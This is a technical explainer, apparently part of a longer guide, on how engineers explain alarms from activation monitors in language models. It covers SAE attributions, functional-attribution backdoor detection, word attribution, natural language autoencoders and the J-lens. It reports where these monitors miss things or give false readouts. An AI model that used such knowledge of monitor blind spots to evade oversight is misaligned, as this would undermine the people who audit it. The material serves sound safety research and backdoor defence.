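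One way to detect this is to copy only the part of the direction that can affect the output. Here that part is $h_2$, which is 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 1. Another way is to replace the whole activation vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which changing one direction in an MLP reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while replacing everything in that MLP changed it by only 8%. Some researchers reply that effects like this can still be meaningful. Such effects may show how to control the model, but an alarm report needs to describe what the model did without the edit.

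Several explanations can pass even strict causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every subset of neurons. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and two different algorithms each passed the causal tests perfectly in several parts of the network.

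Passing a test is weaker evidence for a basis when the search for that basis had fewer restrictions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. The paper's maps passed every test even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. An engineer should therefore choose the candidate bases before looking at the alarm, and run any trained search on an untrained model as a control.

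### A model alarm report

This report uses invented numbers for a Mahalanobis monitor on a stream with 4,096 coordinates. The intervals come from resampling whole conversations.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Score 4,590; threshold 4,320; normal average 4,100 |
| Position | Residual stream after layer 20, before normalisation, token 212 |
| Normal data | 2 million vectors from 40,000 harmless conversations |
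| Baseline | Mean of the normal data |
| Stream coordinates, corr-max | Largest share 0.4% (0.2–0.7%); random rotations give 0.35% |
| SAE A | "Password tools" 6.2% (5.1–7.6%); reconstruction error 74%, compared with 81% on normal inputs |
| SAE B, different seed | "Cracking passwords" 5.8% (4.6–7.3%); reconstruction error 75%, compared with 82% on normal inputs |
| Agreement | Cosine of 0.84 between the two features; on average, 9 of SAE A's top 10 features recur in a resample |
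| Second baseline | Mean of harmless security conversations; "password tools" falls to 1.2% |
| Score after resetting "password tools" | 4,301, below the threshold |
| Behaviour after the reset | Same kind of answer in 47 of 50 runs, compared with 48 of 50 after a random edit of equal size |
| Conclusion | Unusual for general traffic because it concerns password tools, but not in that respect unusual for a security conversation |

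"Password tools" contributes about 285 to the score. This is a small share of the total because normal vectors already score about 4,100 on average, but it is more than half of the excess over that average. The two SAEs give matching accounts of what was unusual, while changing the baseline suggests a harmless reason for it. The largest share among the stream coordinates is close to chance, so the report does not name that coordinate.

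## Explaining an alarm without naming dimensions

Some alarms have no stable explanation in any basis. An engineer can still explain such an alarm by comparing the flagged output with trusted examples, by finding the words in the input that raised the score, or by translating the activation vector into words. These explanations name no coordinates, but they are only partly independent of the basis. Each method also requires a choice that can affect the explanation as much as the basis did.

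### Comparing an output with trusted examples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether a model produces a flagged output in the same way as outputs that the engineer already trusts. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record each output's loss, which rises when the model gives that output a lower probability. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together.

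For example, suppose four changes to the weights shift a trusted output's loss by 1, −1, 2 and −2. If the same changes shift another output's loss by 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1, the two sets of shifts have a correlation of 1. If they instead shift its loss by 1, 1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, so the trusted output doesn't help explain it.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of inputs that the model handles normally, and a separate normal set to guide the changes to the weights.
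2. Use the model's own answer to the flagged input as the output to explain, since the correct answer may be unknown.
3. Starting from the trained weights, take many small steps (the team took 1,000 for language models and 2,000 for image models). Each step moves the weights to reduce the loss on the guiding set, pulls them back towards their trained values and adds random noise.
4. After every step, record the loss of the flagged output and of each trusted one.
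5. Correlate the flagged output's losses with those of each trusted output, and average the correlations. A low average raises an alarm.

This is a way of estimating influence functions, which statisticians use to measure how much one example affects a model's behaviour on another. The classical formula needs the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and a neural network's Hessian generally has no inverse. With the sampling method, the covariance between two losses is approximately

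$$g^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g',$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly the steps follow the guiding set and how strongly they return to the trained weights. Here $\gamma$ plays the same part as the ridge term in a Mahalanobis distance.

The method detected backdoors well. On image models, Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 means perfect. The best version that judges each input separately averaged 0.93, and a version that compares all the test inputs with one another averaged 0.97. The best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. However, the team chose the best threshold for each test, which an engineer couldn't do in advance. On Gemma 2 2B, the Mahalanobis distance and the new method both easily detected a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase,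 with AUROCs of 0.94 and 1.00 respectively. When the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55 and the new method scored 0.98.

The team also tried one of EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models, with a trusted set containing only the accurate character. The version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another separated the two characters perfectly. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so this test was easier than EleutherAI's own. The method did less well at recognising images from unfamiliar but similar datasets, where a simple nearest-neighbour detector beat it.

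The engineer gets an explanation in the form of a list of trusted examples ranked by correlation. If every correlation is low, the engineer can tell that the model handled the flagged input unusually, but not what was unusual about it. Past alarms can make the list more informative. In a model with two backdoors, the method distinguished each backdoor's outputs from the other's and from normal outputs, so an engineer could use it to check whether a new alarm resembles an old one.

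The explanation depends heavily on the trusted set. A harmless question about John the Ripper might match nothing in a set of general conversations but several examples in a set that includes security work. The trusted set can be small, but it has to be clean. In one test, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

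How the correlations are combined also matters. For one attack on a model that recognises traffic signs, averaging over the whole trusted set gave a rating of 0.996. Averaging within each class and taking the highest result gave 0.704.

The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation monitors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running it only on inputs that a faster monitor has flagged.

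### Attributing the score to words in the input

An engineer can also treat the monitor's score as a function of the text. The simplest test is to replace a word, run the model and the monitor again, and see how the score changes. The change in score includes effects that pass through earlier tokens, such as those in the running memory of Reflection AI's probe.

Replacing a word in the prompt can quickly rule out an obvious possible cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and one prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model still answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned champagne instead.

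The replacement text is the baseline. Suppose a distance monitor gives "How does John crack a hash?" a score of 11. Replacing "crack" with "compute" might lower the score to 6, while "break" might lower it only to 10. Deleting "crack" might raise the score to 12, because the sentence no longer makes sense. A distance monitor reacts to strange text, so natural rewrites are safer than deletions.

Replacing one word at a time can miss a cause that the text states twice. If "crack" and "password" are each enough to raise the alarm, replacing only one of them won't stop it. Shapley shares would divide the credit between them, but calculating the shares exactly for 30 words means running the monitor on about a billion versions of the text, so engineers have to estimate them by replacing words in random orders.

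Linear probes allow a cheaper division. If we freeze a network's nonlinear parts at their values for the current input, as RelP does, the rest of the computation is linear. In a model without added constants, the activation vector is then exactly $\sum_t J_te_t$, where $e_t$ is the embedding of input token $t$ and $J_t$ is a matrix that depends on the input. The probe's score becomes

$$s=b+\sum_t w\cdot J_te_t,$$

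with one share for each token. A reader's comment on the forum post *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes exact decompositions of this kind for Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. These shares have a baseline of zero, which doesn't correspond to any word. They also don't predict what would happen if someone replaced a token, because the frozen parts would then change.

Word attributions can be as unstable as lists of coordinates. When Krishna's team compared attribution methods on a news classifier, the methods mostly disagreed about which words mattered. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau's team is also relevant, since the score usually depends on the text in a complicated way. An engineer who wants to know what a word does should replace it several times and report the replacements next to the scores.

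### Describing an activation vector in sentences

Natural language autoencoders turn an activation vector into a few sentences. Fraser-Taliente's team at Anthropic trains two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the describer, receives an activation vector in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

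$$|h-r(z)|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector scaled to length 1, $z$ is the description and $r(z)$ is the rebuilt vector.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and describers that started without preparation wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each vector, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after this preparation and 60–80% after the main training.

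The descriptions seem to carry information through their ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing them, reordering them or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstructions. They also have some causal connection to the model's behaviour. The team took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and added the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the two descriptions to the residual stream. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

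The answers in Russian provide the most useful evidence for explaining alarms. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model reached the word "vodka", as if the user's native language were Russian. The team guessed that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and then found such examples. Anthropic had often failed to find this kind of root cause with individual features.

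In another test, AI agents with access to these descriptions could work out why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 misbehaved, without seeing its training data. SAEs did not reliably help. The descriptions mentioned the cause when the autoencoder used a layer just before the middle of the model, but not when it used a layer two thirds of the way through.

Descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training did not make these rarer. For a passage about Korean history, one description included a historical source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were correct more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. These checks cover only claims about the text, and no one can directly check a claim about what the model was planning. All the tests described here come from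 the company that developed the method.

A description of a flagged vector covers the whole vector, most of which may be ordinary. An engineer can estimate how much of the alarm it accounts for by treating the reconstruction like that of an SAE. If $r$ is the rebuilt vector, scaled to the original length, and $g=\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, then

$$d^2=(r-\mu)\cdot g+(x-r)\cdot g.$$

The first term is the description's share of the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the second is the share from the error, which is the part the description missed. For the point (2, 0) in the two-dimensional example, suppose the rebuilt vector is (1.5, 0.9). It captures 73% of the point's squared length, but the description's share of the squared distance is only 4.33 out of 11.11. The remaining 61% comes from the error.

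The engineer can test a single claim the same way, by deleting it from the description and seeing how far the first term falls. The descriptions can't show that a vector was unusually long, because the describer only receives vectors scaled to a standard length. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so it makes sense to describe only the tokens that raised the alarm and a few harmless ones for comparison.

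### Reading out words with the J-lens

The J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, produces a ranked list of words and needs no trained describer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to an activation vector would affect what the model writes next or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate the average matrix of derivatives

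$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$, normalising the result and multiplying by the unembedding $W_U$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens at the top are the ones that this vector tends to make the model say across many contexts.

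To test the lens, the team gave models problems with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked this unstated step higher than two older lenses did on all six sets of problems. The team also changed the activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer". After the team swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

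The lens can show only single tokens from Claude's vocabulary. There is no single token for "blackmail", so the lens shows only "black". According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the readouts are most informative in layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Readouts from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly show the next word.

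Even in the useful layers, the lens can't express most of an activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of up to about 25 lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance. They also warn that well-practised behaviour may not appear in the readouts, so a harmless list of words doesn't show that an alarm was false.

Derivatives averaged over ordinary prompts may also be a poor fit for flagged inputs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows mathematically how the averaged derivatives relate to the best linear readout, and how the two differ when activations are not Gaussian or the model's response is not linear. A distance monitor flags vectors far from the mean of ordinary activations, where a linear approximation is probably least accurate.

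Outside tests support using the lens cautiously. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which includes a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, calls the lens a useful approximation and says it will probably miss some concepts and show false ones. A comment on the review describes a test on a model that silently followed hints. A detector built on the lens scored 0.746 and one based on word counts scored 0.690, a lead too small to meet the test's preset standard.

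Researchers have already improved the lens in two ways. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard noisy groups. It recovered intermediate steps more reliably than the original. Gurnee's team also built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words, including ones that span several tokens. For each word $w$, it averages the activations from passages that lead up to that word and calculates

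$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the word's average and $\lambda$ is a ridge term. This lens does show "blackmail", though it sometimes skips an intermediate step and shows the final answer.

A list of top words describes the vector, but it doesn't show which words relate to the alarm. Dividing the score among the lens directions would bring back the problems of overcomplete dictionaries, because there are more tokens than dimensions. An engineer can instead calculate each direction's reconstruction-based contribution, which doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary, and check whether the same words rank just as high on harmless inputs.

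### Whether a rotation changes these explanations

To test whether these methods depend on the basis, an engineer can rotate the residual stream by $Q$, adjust the weights to keep the model's outputs the same, and convert the monitor to the new basis.

For trusted examples, the adjustment rotates the long list of the model's weights by some matrix $R$ with $RR^\top=I$. The gradients become $Rg$ and $Rg'$, the Hessian becomes $RHR^\top$, and

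$$(Rg)^\top(\beta RHR^\top+\gamma I)^{-1}Rg'=g^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g'.$$

The influence therefore stays the same, like a ridge version of the Mahalanobis distance. The proof requires the engineer to multiply RMSNorm's gains into the weight matrices first and leave them out of the sampling, because each gain acts on one coordinate. Keenan and colleagues use a sampler that sets a separate step size for each weight, as Adam does. Such a sampler should approach the same result in a long run, but the result of a short run could depend on the axes.

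A rotation doesn't change the words of the input, so attributions to words stay the same as long as the score does. But if the score depends on the axes, as a refitted diagonal Mahalanobis distance does, different words may appear responsible after the rotation.

For a natural language autoencoder, the engineer can multiply each vector by $Q^\top$ before passing it to the describer. The describer's wording will still vary between attempts, as it did before the rotation, but the probability of each description will stay the same. Training a new describer in the rotated coordinates could change the descriptions if the optimiser depends on the axes. Retraining in the original coordinates with a different random seed could also change them.

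For the J-lens, both layers rotate, so $J_\ell$ becomes $QJ_\ell Q^\top$ and $W_U$ becomes $W_UQ^\top$. Leaving out the normalisation, which a rotation doesn't affect once its gains are in the matrices, the scores are

$$W_UQ^\top\,QJ_\ell Q^\top\,Qh=W_UJ_\ell h.$$

The readout is therefore the same. This result relies on taking the mean of the derivatives. Gurnee's team also tried taking the median of each matrix entry, which does depend on the axes. For example, the entry-by-entry median of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) is (0, 0). If the axes turn 45 degrees anticlockwise, the median becomes (0.71, 0) in the new coordinates, which is a different point.

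| Explanation | Same after rotation and conversion? | How the axes can still matter | Choice that replaces the basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples | Yes, with an ideal sampler | Separate step sizes for each weight | Trusted set and approximation of influence |
| Words in the input | Yes | A score that depends on the coordinates | Replacement text and size of the units |
| Natural language autoencoder | Yes, apart from random wording | Retraining the describer | Trained describer and layer |
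| J-lens | Yes, with the mean | Entry-by-entry medians | Vocabulary, prompts and layer |

An engineer can test the choices in the last column one at a time, as in the previous section. Changing the replacement text or the trusted set takes little compute, but retraining a describer takes a lot. The main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.
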